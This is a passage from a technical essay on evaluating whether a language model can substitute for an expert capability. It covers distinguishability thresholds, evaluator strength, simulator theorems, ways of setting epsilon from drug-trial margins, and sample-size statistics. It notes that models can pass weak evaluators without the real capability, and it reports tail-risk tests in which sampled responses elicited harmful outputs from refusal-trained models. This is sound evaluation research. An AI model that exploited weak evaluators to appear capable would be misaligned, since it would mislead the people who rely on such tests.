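If the model is wrong on a share a of questions, and the model and the evaluator are both wrong on a share c, the distinction is |a − 2c|. This is zero when the evaluator is also wrong on exactly half of the questions the model gets wrong, so even a model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time can pass at ε = 0.

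The formula also shows how accurate the evaluator has to be. If the evaluator's error rate is b, the shared errors can't exceed b, so the distinction is at least a − 2b. To be certain of failing every model with an error rate of 20 per cent at ε = 0.10, the evaluator must be wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of questions. A much weaker evaluator would be enough if its errors were independent of the model's, but testers can't assume that, as suggested by the finding that nine judges had the value of two votes.

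### Agents that examine their own imitators

In Mitropolsky's test, the agent being imitated is also the examiner, so the examiner always has the abilities that the imitator needs. The games between language models use this setup and show that an examiner with the necessary abilities may still use them poorly.

In a smaller experiment with a fixed number of questions, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate against Gemini's imitation of it rose from 40 per cent with one question to 90 per cent with three or more. Ministral 8B remained easy for Gemini to fool however many questions it could ask, so extra questions don't help an evaluator that can't choose useful ones.

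Some of Claude's strength came from recognising style. Mitropolsky and colleagues repeated some games but told Claude not to use clues about identity or style and to ask at least one question about mathematics, science or a similar subject. Claude then rejected Qwen3's imitation in 7 of 25 games, down from 24 of 25. When they also told Claude to ask the hardest questions it could still check, the number rose to 15. A tester interested in reasoning could easily mistake Claude's original success for evidence of reasoning.

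An examiner can also be too strong in a way that is irrelevant to the imitator's capability. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine an agent that asks its partner for a password stored in the agent's configuration. Every copy of the agent knows the password and no imitator does, so the distinction is 1 however capable the imitator is. They propose letting the imitator question a copy of the target before the game, so it can ask for the password. With this preparation, Gemini's imitation of Claude went from clearly distinguishable to essentially indistinguishable.

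To rank agents by this test, we would like it to be transitive, so that if A passes against B and B passes against C, A also passes against C. But by passing against B, A shows only that it can do what B asks of it, and B may never ask it to imitate C. We therefore can't conclude that A can imitate C just because B can. The change of examiner from B to C is a further obstacle.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove transitivity under conditions that close these gaps. For C to have a guessing advantage of at most 0.10 over A, the following are sufficient, apart from some minor assumptions:

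- In at least 10 per cent of its games as examiner, B asks its partner to imitate C and then questions it as C would.
- B's guessing advantage over A is at most 0.0025.
- C's guessing advantage over B is at most 0.025.
- B's imitation of C as an examiner is within 0.025 of the real C in statistical distance.
- With probability at least 0.975, A imitates C at least as well when asked directly as when it is already imitating B.

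The limit of 0.0025 is strict because B may test for C in only a tenth of its games. An advantage of 0.025 in those games adds only 0.0025 to B's overall advantage. Measuring an advantage that small would take very many games. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that today's language models satisfy the conditions.

In the games, with ε = 0, A also passed against C in just under 60 per cent of the chains in which A passed against B and B passed against C. Each acceptance rate came from only 25 to 40 games, so chance may explain some of the exceptions. Using a fixed examiner avoids most of this problem, for the same reason that the triangle inequality holds for a fixed evaluator.

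### How large a model has to be to pass

The evaluator's size also determines how small a model can be and still pass. In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, which relates the two sizes. In the lemma, the size of a model or an evaluator is the number of gates in a circuit, each of which performs one simple logical operation.

*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) states a version for yes-no questions. Each question is a random string of n bits, and the capability answers yes with a probability that may depend on the question in any way. The evaluator sees one question and one answer. For every size s and every ε, there is a model of size at most a constant times s/ε² whose distinction is at most ε for every evaluator of size s or less. Theorists call such a model a simulator.

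The size limit doesn't depend on how hard the capability is. We can show this by starting with a model that answers yes to every question with probability 1/2 and correcting it step by step. If some evaluator of size s has a distinction above ε, we shift the model's probability of yes by ε on the questions where the evaluator's verdict depends on the answer, in the direction that brings the two acceptance rates closer. We then repeat this with any other evaluator that still has a distinction above ε.

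For example, suppose the questions ask whether a combination of drugs is dangerous, 30 per cent of them mention warfarin, a blood thinner, and the right answer to all of those is yes. An evaluator accepts if the question mentions warfarin and the answer is yes. It accepts the capability 30 per cent of the time and the starting model 15 per cent, a distinction of 0.15. With ε = 0.10, one correction raises the model's probability of answering yes to warfarin questions from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers the distinction to 0.12. A second raises the probability to 0.7 and lowers the distinction to 0.09, which is below ε, so the model passes. It still wrongly calls 30 per cent of the dangerous warfarin combinations safe.

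Each correction reduces the average squared difference between the model's and the capability's probabilities of yes by more than ε². This difference is at most ¼ at the start and can't fall below zero, so the process ends after fewer than 1/(4ε²) corrections, or fewer than 25 when ε = 0.10. Each correction adds a circuit about as large as one evaluator, which gives the limit of s/ε².

So a model somewhat larger than the evaluators can pass without learning the capability. If the right answers look random to every small circuit, a model that tosses a coin passes, although half its answers are wrong. However, the theorem is narrower than a real test because its evaluators can't choose their questions. In the factoring example, the evaluator exposes the model by choosing the number.

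### Models that fool larger evaluators

The lemma might suggest that a large enough evaluator solves the problem, and Trevisan and his co-authors gave examples in which it does. In one, they first fix the size of the simulator and then choose a target capability slightly too complex for any circuit of that size. The target comes from a family of hash functions, which scramble their inputs. No simulator of the fixed size predicts the answers much better than chance, but an evaluator roughly n times larger can compute the right answers and expose the simulator.

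In that example, the choice of target depends on the simulator's size. Dwork and Tankala reverse the order:

- In the regularity lemma, for every target and every evaluator size s, there is a simulator somewhat larger than s that fools all evaluators up to size s.
- In their theorem, for every target there is some size s, below a ceiling that doesn't depend on the target, and a simulator of size at most s that fools all evaluators up to size s^k. The power k can be any whole number, such as 100.

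The simulator in the theorem is called a supersimulator. The earlier example doesn't contradict the theorem, because a simulator with a million gates may be able to compute exactly a target that no simulator with 1,000 gates can imitate. No evaluator could then tell the larger simulator from the target.

The proof again relies on a limited number of corrections. It starts with a small simulator. If any evaluator up to the k-th power of the simulator's size can tell it from the target, that evaluator is used to correct the simulator, which becomes much larger. The same step is then repeated with evaluators up to the k-th power of the new size. Each correction reduces the average squared difference between the simulator and the target by at least a fixed amount, so after a limited number of corrections the simulator reaches a size at which no evaluator in the allowed range can tell the two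 apart.

For k = 100 and ε = 0.10, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) gives a ceiling on size of n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰, far beyond anything that anyone could build. Dwork and Tankala point out that a supersimulator exists even when the target is too complex for any polynomial-size circuit to approximate accurately. No rule such as "make the evaluator ten times as large as the model" can therefore guarantee, for every capability, that a model which passes at ε = 0.10 gives accurate answers.

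### What ordinary training can achieve

These theorems show that a model exists but don't show that training would find it. Cao and Vempala's theorem about next-token prediction goes further, because its model comes from minimising the ordinary training loss. The trainer doesn't need to know any of the evaluators that will fail to tell the model from the target.

The proof uses a successful evaluator to build a better model. Suppose an evaluator looks at windows of k tokens and flags those with an unclosed bracket. It flags 20 per cent of the model's continuations and 10 per cent of the real ones, so its advantage is the difference, 0.10. Multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−0.10), about 0.905, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 reduces the model's share of flagged continuations to 18.4 per cent. Cao and Vempala show that an adjustment of this kind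 lowers the loss per token by at least a²/4k, where a is the evaluator's advantage, and that a slightly larger network can carry it out.

It follows that if a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by ε²/4k, no evaluator within the size limits has an advantage above ε. This gives a stopping rule. Train a network at one size and another at the next size up, and keep the smaller one if the improvement is below ε²/4k. With ε = 0.1 and windows of 100 tokens, the threshold is

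0.1² / (4 × 100) = 0.000025 per token.

A fall in the loss from 2.000000 to 1.999975 would be just enough to require another round.

The loss can't keep falling by this amount forever, so only a limited number of sizes fail the rule. With an alphabet of 256 symbols and the same ε and k, at most about 222,000 sizes fail. The trainer picks the starting size at random from a range of ten times as many sizes, so two networks are enough with probability at least 0.9.

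The network's size is at most a constant times

k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴,

where ℓ is the size of the largest evaluator that it has to fool. The fourth power arises because the proof may need about k/ε² adjustments and the size of the network grows with the square of their number. Halving ε multiplies the size limit by 16. With k = 100, ℓ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 110 billion network nodes before the unknown constant.

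The limit on running time is much worse, since it grows exponentially with the length of the window. To adjust the probabilities exactly, the network in the proof goes through every possible continuation of k tokens, and does so again inside every later adjustment. For the same k and ε, even with an alphabet of two symbols and all unknown constants set to 1, the limit has more than 300,000 digits. Cao and Vempala think exponential time is probably unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as numbers followed by their prime factors.

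The theorem also assumes conditions that commercial training doesn't meet. It covers recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, whereas most current language models are transformers. It requires the trainer to find the lowest possible loss at each size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The loss is an average over the true distribution of text, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents it would take to estimate that average well enough. Their theorem makes it plausible that large models pass against small evaluators that read short passages, but it doesn't prove that any existing model does.

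### Passing by memorising samples

A model can also pass a weak evaluator by returning stored examples. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved this for systems that train a generator, which produces samples such as images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell those samples from real ones. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a discriminator with p parameters can't distinguish the real distribution from a generator that has memorised about p/ε² real samples and returns one at random. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million samples.

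The reason is that a limited class contains only finitely many different evaluators. Each one's acceptance rate on a long list of real samples is very likely to be close to its acceptance rate on the whole distribution, and if the list is long enough, this holds for every evaluator in the class at once. For example, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ evaluators that look at one sample and that a tester could describe in 1,000 bits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, shows that about 35,000 stored samples are enough to keep the distinction of every one of them at or below 0.10, with probability 99 per cent.

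Arora and colleagues point out that training the discriminator on more real samples doesn't help, because its capacity is still limited to p parameters. An evaluator can do better if it sees several outputs together. A generator with 35,000 stored samples has about an even chance of repeating itself within 220 outputs and a 97 per cent chance within 500. If real samples almost never repeat, the very simple rule of looking for duplicates among 500 outputs gives the evaluator a distinction of about 0.97.

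The result applies most directly to capabilities where the request is always the same but the responses vary endlessly, such as writing an invented patient's case history. Memorised samples are much less useful to a model that has to answer whatever the evaluator asks, because if the questions are varied enough, the model will not have stored answers to most of them.

Generators can also escape detection without copying whole samples. Arora and colleagues prove that a mixture of a moderate number of small generators can produce outputs that no discriminator of limited size can tell from real data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the proof doesn't show whether training would find such a mixture or whether its outputs would cover the whole variety of the real distribution.

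Enlarging the class of evaluators reduces this risk but makes it easier for an evaluator to memorise the samples. Given two sets of 1,000 responses from the same pharmacists, a very large evaluator can memorise which response belongs to which set and tell the sets apart perfectly. The measured distinction between the capability and itself would then be 1. Arora and colleagues show that standard measures of distance, which correspond to very rich classes of evaluators, fail in this way for any practical number of samples. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting compromise, a class large enough to identify the true distribution but small enough for its results to hold beyond the samples.

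A tester who trains an evaluator can guard against the false alarm by measuring its distinction on responses held out of training. The evaluator that memorised both sets of pharmacists' responses would then correctly have a distinction near zero. A larger evaluator usually needs more training responses before its advantage carries over to new ones, so making it larger without adding training responses may not make it stronger.

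## Setting the threshold epsilon

The tester can reach a verdict only by comparing the distinction with ε. The definition allows any ε between 0 and 1, so the tester needs a reason for choosing a value, and the best reasons come from the job the model will do. Someone plans to use the model in place of the real capability, and ε limits how much may change when they do.

The tester should write ε down before seeing any results, because someone who has just measured a distinction of 0.08 can find reasons to set ε at 0.10. Drug regulators face the same problem in trials that compare a new drug with an established one, where the "margin" is the largest difference they will tolerate. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing the margin afterwards, because it is hard to show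 convincingly that the data didn't influence the choice.

### Any program that uses the system is an evaluator

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer the dose questions its pharmacists now answer. For each prescription, a program sends the system a few questions and prints a label, and a checker then decides whether the dose on the label is unsafe. The program and the checker together form an evaluator, even though nobody designed them as a test, because they send queries, read responses and end with a yes or a no.

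Call this evaluator e and let "accept" stand for "the label is unsafe". The absolute value makes it irrelevant which of the two verdicts we call acceptance. Then

|Pr[unsafe label with g] − Pr[unsafe label with μ]| = dist_e(g, μ).

Suppose every evaluator in a class that contains e has a distinction of at most ε. Then replacing the pharmacists with the model changes the probability of an unsafe label by at most ε. The same limit holds for every yes-or-no outcome of every program in the class, including programs not yet written. Mitropolsky describes this benefit for pseudorandom numbers, which can replace truly random ones in any later task, such as encryption, without detectably changing the result.

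The argument also applies to quantities such as cost. Suppose a mistake costs a whole number of pounds, up to £500. The average cost per use is the sum, over every amount from £1 to £500, of the probability that the cost is at least that amount. Whether the cost is at least a given amount is a yes-or-no outcome, so each of the 500 probabilities can change by at most ε, and the average cost can change by at most £500 × ε. At ε = 0.05, that is £25 per use.

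All of this holds only if the class of evaluators contains the intended use. A program that sends 500 queries falls outside a class limited to 100. If the hospital cares whether patients become ill, the evaluator includes the patient's body and so falls outside any class of small programs. Murty and colleagues acknowledge that real uses may not fit the class, and they warn against using their definition as a "rubber stamp" in place of a case-by-case assessment before release. Testing with only one evaluator, such as a written examination, puts no limit on unsafe labels unless the examination result and the label depend on the same mistakes.

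When the class does contain the use, the tester can work backwards to ε:

1. Name the outcome to be limited.
2. Find out how often it occurs with the real capability.
3. Ask the people who will bear the consequences how often they could accept it.
4. Set ε to the difference between the two rates.

If 0.2 per cent of the pharmacists' labels are unsafe and the hospital could accept 0.3 per cent, ε is the difference, 0.001. If several outcomes matter, ε is the smallest of their differences.

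### Rare outcomes

An ε of 0.05 is strict for common outcomes but loose for rare ones. If a harm occurs in 1 per cent of uses with the real capability, it may occur in 6 per cent with a model that passes.

| Rate with the real capability | Highest rate allowed at ε = 0.05 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 6% | 6 times |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 times |

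The third column gives the worst case. Many models that pass will fall far below it, but a tester who knows only that a model passed can't rule it out. To guarantee that a harm's rate at most doubles, ε must be no larger than the original rate.

Drug trials involve the same choice between differences and ratios. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) notes that the ratio of two risks may be more stable than the difference between them when the underlying risk varies between populations. A tester can therefore agree on a ratio first and then convert it to ε for each setting. For example, allowing at most one and a half times as many unsafe labels gives ε = 0.005 in a ward where 1 per cent of labels are unsafe, and ε = 0.0005 in one where 0.1 per cent are.

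### A million uses

Suppose a model answers one question in 1,000 wrongly, while the target capability is never wrong. An evaluator that asks 100 questions and requires every answer to be right has a distinction of about 0.095, so the model passes at ε = 0.1. That result is correct for 100 questions, but the same model makes about 1,000 errors in a million uses.

Someone might want the limit of 0.1 to apply to any outcome of all million uses taken together, such as "at least one answer was wrong". Because differences can add up from one query to the next, the general bound then requires a per-use ε of

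0.1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. Here the per-use ε limits the total variation distance between the two systems' responses to every possible query.

A limit this strict makes sense if a single failure would be a disaster, for instance if the model gave someone working instructions for a weapon, but it doesn't suit ordinary mistakes. Suppose the pharmacists make 1,000 errors in a million answers and the model makes 1,100. An evaluator that counts all the errors and accepts if there are no more than 1,050 has a distinction of about 0.88. The model therefore fails at any reasonable ε, although it makes only one more error per 10,000 answers than the pharmacists do.

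When harms add up, the expected number of errors is the better target. The expected number of extra errors is the increase per use multiplied by the number of uses, even if the errors come in clusters. A hospital that can tolerate 200 extra errors in a million answers therefore needs a per-use ε of 0.0002. That is 2,000 times as large as one in ten million, and it applies to only one evaluator, which draws a question at the frequencies of real use and checks the answer. The expected number doesn't reflect timing, however. A fault that gives 200 patients the wrong dose on one morning is worse than the same 200 errors spread over a year, and a hospital worried about such a fault should set a separate limit for it.

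Multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, which is a good estimate of the probability of at least one failure only when it is well below 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the two for a model that receives a million queries a day and responds harmfully to one in a million. This model produces one harmful response a day on average, but the probability of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.63. More than a third of days would have none.

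Their experiments show how much a short test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it produced 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74 per cent of the requests led to at least one harmful response. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so multiplying a rate measured on one wording by a million gives an unreliable estimate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by extrapolating from the requests most likely to cause harm in a small test. They report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had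 tested.

### Why cryptography asks for less than any constant

Cryptographers require an attacker's advantage to be so small that even many repetitions hardly matter. A cryptographic scheme usually has a key whose length, n, the user can increase. The advantage is negligible if, for every power c, it is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n³ isn't, because it is never smaller than 1/n⁴.

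This requirement is needed because an efficient attacker can make many attempts, where "efficient" means that the number of attempts grows no faster than some power of n. Suppose the attacker makes n⁵ attempts. If the advantage per attempt is 1/n³, the bound for all attempts together is n², which is above 1 and guarantees nothing. If the advantage per attempt is 1/2ⁿ, the bound is n⁵/2ⁿ, which is still negligible, at about 10⁻²⁸ for a 128-bit key.

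Unlike a cryptosystem, a finished model has no key to lengthen, so its distinction for a given evaluator is a single number, which can't be below every inverse polynomial unless it is zero. Cryptographers also prove that an advantage is tiny by starting from an assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Nobody has such a proof for a model that answers pharmacy questions, so testers have to estimate the distinction from runs. A smaller ε requires far more runs, and may also require a much larger model to pass.

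The constants used in model evaluation therefore have a practical justification, but they add up quickly over repeated use. If each use can change the outcome by 0.05, the simple bound on the total change reaches 1 after 20 uses. The same happens when systems are combined. If a hospital program consults five specialists and each is replaced with a model that passes at ε = 0.05, the final outcome may change by as much as 0.25. Keeping the total to at most 0.05 requires dividing it among the five models, for instance by giving each an ε of 0.01. A cryptographer who combines a few thousand components with negligible advantages doesn't have to do this, at least in theory, because the total is still negligible.

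The definition of pseudointelligence partly addresses this by requiring that a model learner be able to reach every ε above zero if it receives enough samples. But the number of samples needed may be very large. If it grows in proportion to 1/ε², reducing ε to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples, and reaching an ε of one in ten million takes on the order of 100 trillion.

A constant ε can still support a clear claim if its limits are stated with it. Hasan includes the number of queries, the computing budget and the class of adversaries in the definition, alongside ε, and ties the result to a stated distribution of prompts. Anyone who plans to make more queries than the definition allows can see that the claim doesn't cover them.

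### What can justify a number

The most direct way to justify ε is from the original rate of the harm, because ε is then in units that the people affected can understand. This only works if someone knows that rate. Hospitals may have records of dispensing errors, but many organisations have never counted their staff's mistakes.

Costs can also limit ε. Suppose the model saves £3 per label, and an unsafe label costs £6,000 on average. The savings cover the extra harm as long as the probability of an unsafe label rises by less than 3/6,000, or 0.0005. If the hospital wrongly accepts a model that raises the probability by 0.002, the extra harm costs £12 per label on average, so the hospital loses £9 after the £3 saving. If it wrongly rejects a model that is as safe as the pharmacists, it loses the £3 saving. Since the first mistake costs three times as much here, a cautious hospital would set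 ε below the break-even point of 0.0005. This calculation suits invoices better than medicines, because the hospital keeps the £3 while the patient suffers the unsafe dose.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, account for cost in the threshold when they test whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out one annotator at a time and count how often the model's label matches the remaining annotators' labels at least as well as the left-out annotator's does, and how often the reverse is true. They then subtract ε from the human's score to account for the expense of human work. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

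These values don't carry over to a distinction, because they apply to a difference between two winning rates. In the experiment behind them, Calderon and his co-authors tried a range of thresholds with four models on up to ten datasets. Above 0.3 the models passed almost everywhere, and below 0.05 they failed almost everywhere. The choice of ε therefore mattered most in this experiment between 0.05 and 0.3, where some models passed and others failed, but lying in that range doesn't make a threshold acceptable.

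Drug regulators are more cautious about such allowances. The FDA accepts that a wider margin may be justified for a drug shown to have another important advantage, such as better safety. The European Medicines Agency would not let a company planning a trial widen the margin for advantages it only expects, and wants the trial to demonstrate them separately. The stricter practice seems right where a model's mistakes harm other people, even though a model's price is easier to predict than a drug's side effects. The tester can base ε only on the harm, and the hospital can weigh the savings once the result is known.

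#### The difference between two experts

Pharmacists differ from one another, and it seems unreasonable to demand that a model be closer to them than they are to each other. A tester can measure this difference by running the same evaluator on two pharmacists. If the evaluator accepts the first in 94 per cent of runs and the second in 90 per cent, its distinction between them is 0.04, which is a natural candidate for ε.

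The rate at which experts disagree is a different quantity and is much too large to use as ε. In two of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, pairs of experts chose the same label only 66 and 69 per cent of the time, but it would be a mistake to set ε to 0.34 or 0.31 on that basis. Two experts who each toss a coin to choose between two acceptable answers disagree half the time, yet no evaluator can tell them apart, so their distinction is zero.

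If the second pharmacist scored lower because she was careless, even a correctly measured ε of 0.04 lets a model pass with an equally low score. Calderon and his co-authors recommend a smaller ε when the annotators are unreliable, so disagreement between people makes the threshold in their test stricter.

#### Margins in drug trials

Regulators have the most developed practice of setting such thresholds. The FDA distinguishes two margins. M₁ is the established drug's entire effect compared with a placebo, so a new drug that falls short of the established one by that much may have no effect. M₂ is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect. It is a matter of clinical judgment, but it can never exceed M₁.

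The FDA set a margin this way when it evaluated reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier placebo-controlled trials of the established drug, streptokinase, together suggested that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The FDA cautiously took the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, 2.1 points, as M₁. Reteplase had to keep at least half of that benefit, a fraction chosen by clinical judgment, so M₂ was 1.05 points. A trial ruled out a death rate that much higher than streptokinase's, and the FDA approved reteplase. This margin, for an outcome as serious as death, was about a fifth of an ε of 0.05.

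A model tester can find the counterpart of M₁ by running the test on a useless system. Suppose the evaluator accepts pharmacists in 95 per cent of runs and a program that picks doses at random in 15 per cent. M₁ is then 0.80, and the random program would pass at any ε of 0.80 or more. A tester who uses invented patients can measure M₁ directly, whereas regulators usually have to estimate it from old trials and assume that the effect hasn't changed, because it is often unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective drug exists.

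Halving M₁, as in the reteplase case, would give an ε of 0.40, which is far too high for doses. The European Medicines Agency makes the general point that a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable, so a fraction needs its own clinical justification. The tester has to decide which fault would be unacceptable and set ε below the evaluator's distinction for a system with that fault. Because that distinction depends on the evaluator, the tester has to choose the threshold and the evaluator together. For the pharmacist with 5 per cent of the doses changed, ε has to be below 0.08 if the evaluator requires 18 right answers out of 20, but 0.10 is strict enough if it requires all 20.

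Sometimes the tester can't do enough runs to establish the ε that the use requires. When a company's trial has this problem, the agency wants the company to acknowledge that the trial can't demonstrate the claim to the expected standard, and doesn't accept an "arbitrary achievable margin" as a substitute.

#### No correct constant

Nobody in this literature names a value of epsilon that suits every test. Murty and colleagues recommend no value, and Mitropolsky suggests that the right one for his own test might depend on the number of rounds. Hasan reports how far training reduced a model's distinguishability but sets no threshold for passing. Calderon and colleagues accept any value a researcher can reasonably justify. A universal value would be hard to defend because an epsilon of 0.05 barely affects a common outcome but allows a rare harm to become 51 times as frequent.

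### One model at four thresholds

The model that errs once in 1,000 answers has a distinction of about 0.095 for the evaluator that asks 100 questions and requires every answer to be right. The table shows whether the model passes at each of four thresholds, and what a pass would allow us to conclude. The third column relies on the earlier assumption that the real capability is never wrong. The fourth shows the most errors a passing model could make under that assumption, if errors are also independent and equally likely on every question. The last column applies only if every evaluator in a class that contains the intended use, not just this one, has a distinction of at most ε.

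| ε | Verdict | What a pass permits one to say about 100 questions | Most errors in a million answers | A harm that occurs in 1% of uses may rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Pass | "The chance of any wrong answer is at most 20%" | about 2,230 | 21% |
| 0.1 | Pass | "The chance of any wrong answer is at most 10%" | about 1,050 | 11% |
| 0.05 | Fail | "The chance of any wrong answer is at most 5%" | about 510 | 6% |
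| 0.01 | Fail | "The chance of any wrong answer is at most 1%" | about 100 | 2% |

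## Estimating the distinction from a finite number of runs

Nobody can observe an acceptance rate directly, so a tester has to estimate the distinction from a limited number of runs and allow for chance before comparing it with ε. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the evaluator, ε and the number of runs per arm, n.
2. Run n complete interactions with the model and n with the real capability.
3. Subtract the capability's acceptance rate from the model's, keeping the sign.
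4. Compute an interval around this difference.
5. Pass the model only if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

If the evaluator accepts the model in a share a of its runs and the capability in a share b, the usual 95 per cent interval is

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/n].

If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference. The interval is widest when both rates are near one half, because verdicts then vary most from run to run.

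| Interval | Runs per arm, rates near 0.5 | Runs per arm, rates near 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | about 770 | about 150 |
| ±0.02 | about 4,800 | about 910 |
| ±0.01 | about 19,200 | about 3,650 |

A small test tends to make a good model look worse than it is. With 100 runs per arm and rates near one half, a perfect copy of the capability shows an apparent distinction of 0.056 on average. This happens because the two observed rates are rarely equal, and the absolute value makes every chance difference positive.

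Extra model runs can't make up for a small reference arm. With 100 reference runs and rates near one half, the interval is never narrower than about ±0.10, even with unlimited model runs. An interval of ±0.05 requires at least 385 reference runs, which would cost about $3.5 million at the $9,123 per expert attempt that Jaffe and Sherburn reported.

### Counting interactions, not queries

Each run contributes one verdict, however many queries it contains. Suppose a tester holds 50 conversations of 20 questions each, and the first answer determines whether the rest are right, so the model gets either all 20 right or none. The tester then has only 50 independent results. If the model succeeds in about half the conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is ±0.14. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would wrongly narrow it to ±0.03.

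The runs also have to vary in whatever the claim covers. If the evaluator sends the same 20 questions in every run, 1,000 runs give a precise measurement of the evaluator's distinction on those questions but no evidence about any others. If one pharmacist answers in every reference run, the test compares the model with that pharmacist rather than with pharmacists in general.

If the evaluator fixes its questions in advance, the tester can use fewer runs by sending the same questions to both systems and comparing the verdicts in pairs. Pairs with equal verdicts add nothing to the difference, so the noise comes only from pairs whose verdicts differ. If 10 per cent of pairs differ, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 150 pairs instead of 770 runs per arm.

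### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose an evaluator accepts the model in 265 of 500 runs and the capability in 250 of 500. The difference is 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.09. Since the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant. But the interval also extends above 0.05, so the result doesn't show that the distinction is at most 0.05.

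A significance test assumes that the rates are equal and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. When the rates do differ, a test with fewer runs is more likely to miss the difference. With 20 runs per arm and true acceptance rates of 0.70 and 0.50, about three-quarters of tests show no significant difference, although the distinction is 0.20.

Equivalence testing reverses the assumption and presumes that the distinction is at least ε in one direction or the other. The tester passes the model only if the data rule this out, which they do when the whole 95 per cent interval lies between −ε and ε. A model with a true distinction of exactly ε then passes in at most about 2.5 per cent of tests. Testers who can accept a 5 per cent risk of passing such a model use a 90 per cent interval.

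An equivalence test needs more runs than it takes to narrow the interval to ±ε. With 770 runs per arm the interval is ±0.05, so at ε = 0.05 a model passes only if the observed difference is almost exactly zero. A perfect copy needs about 2,600 runs per arm to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. For the same chance, a model with a true distinction of 0.02 needs about 5,800 runs per arm, and one with a true distinction of 0.04 needs about 52,500.

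With enough runs, a model can show a statistically significant difference from the capability and still pass. If the observed difference is 0.02 after 50,000 runs per arm, the confidence interval is about 0.014 to 0.026, which excludes zero but is well below a threshold epsilon of 0.05.

### Separate thresholds for passing and failing

The same interval can also support a fail, if it lies entirely above ε or entirely below −ε. An interval that crosses ε or −ε, like the one from −0.03 to 0.09, is inconclusive. If a model's true distinction is almost exactly ε, no fixed number of runs will reliably show whether it passes.

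A tester who needs a verdict every time can choose two thresholds, a lower one at which a model should nearly always pass and a higher one at which it should nearly always fail. Suppose these are 0.02 and 0.05, and the tester passes the model if the observed distinction is below 0.035. With about 6,000 runs per arm and rates near one half, the risk of a wrong verdict is at most 5 per cent for models whose true distinction is at most 0.02 or at least 0.05. Models in between may get either verdict. Raising the lower threshold to 0.04 would narrow the gap from 0.03 to 0.01 but require nine times as many runs, about 54,000 per arm.

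### When the model makes no mistakes

The interval formula fails if every run ends in acceptance, because it gives a width of zero. When the real capability is always right by definition, a simpler rule applies. A model with error rate p answers n independent questions without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n answers without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n. For 300 answers the bound is 1 per cent, and for 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. With one error the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n.

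The rule requires few labels but often fails models that are only as good as people. The hospital that could accept 0.3 per cent unsafe labels could pass a model after 1,000 labels with none unsafe. A model exactly as safe as the pharmacists, whose labels are unsafe 0.2 per cent of the time, would pass only 14 per cent of such tests. Measuring the difference between the model's and the pharmacists' rates to within ±0.001 instead takes about 15,300 labels from each.

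### Stopping a test early

The error rates above assume that the tester fixes n in advance. If the tester instead computes the interval at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as it lies within ε, a bad model has five opportunities to pass by chance. A model with a true distinction of exactly ε then passes in about 7 per cent of tests instead of 2.5 per cent.

The 3/n rule has the same weakness. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 questions to show an error rate below 0.001, sees one mistake, and continues to 4,740 questions because a test of that length allows one mistake. A model with an error rate of exactly 0.001 then has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

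One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the planned looks. With five looks, the tester replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.58, which takes about 73 per cent more runs for an interval of the same width. If the number of looks isn't fixed in advance, the tester can assign 1/2 of the risk to the first, 1/6 to the second, 1/12 to the third, and 1/(k(k + 1)) to the k-th. These fractions never add up to more than 1. Stopping early to refuse a pass needs no correction, because it can't produce a false pass.

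### Several estimates from one test

A hospital may want a separate error rate for each of ten wards. Wu and colleagues prove that if the wards' questions have nothing in common, the number of answers must grow in proportion to m/ε², where m is the number of wards and ε is the error allowed in each estimate. Estimating only the worst ward's rate is no easier in general.

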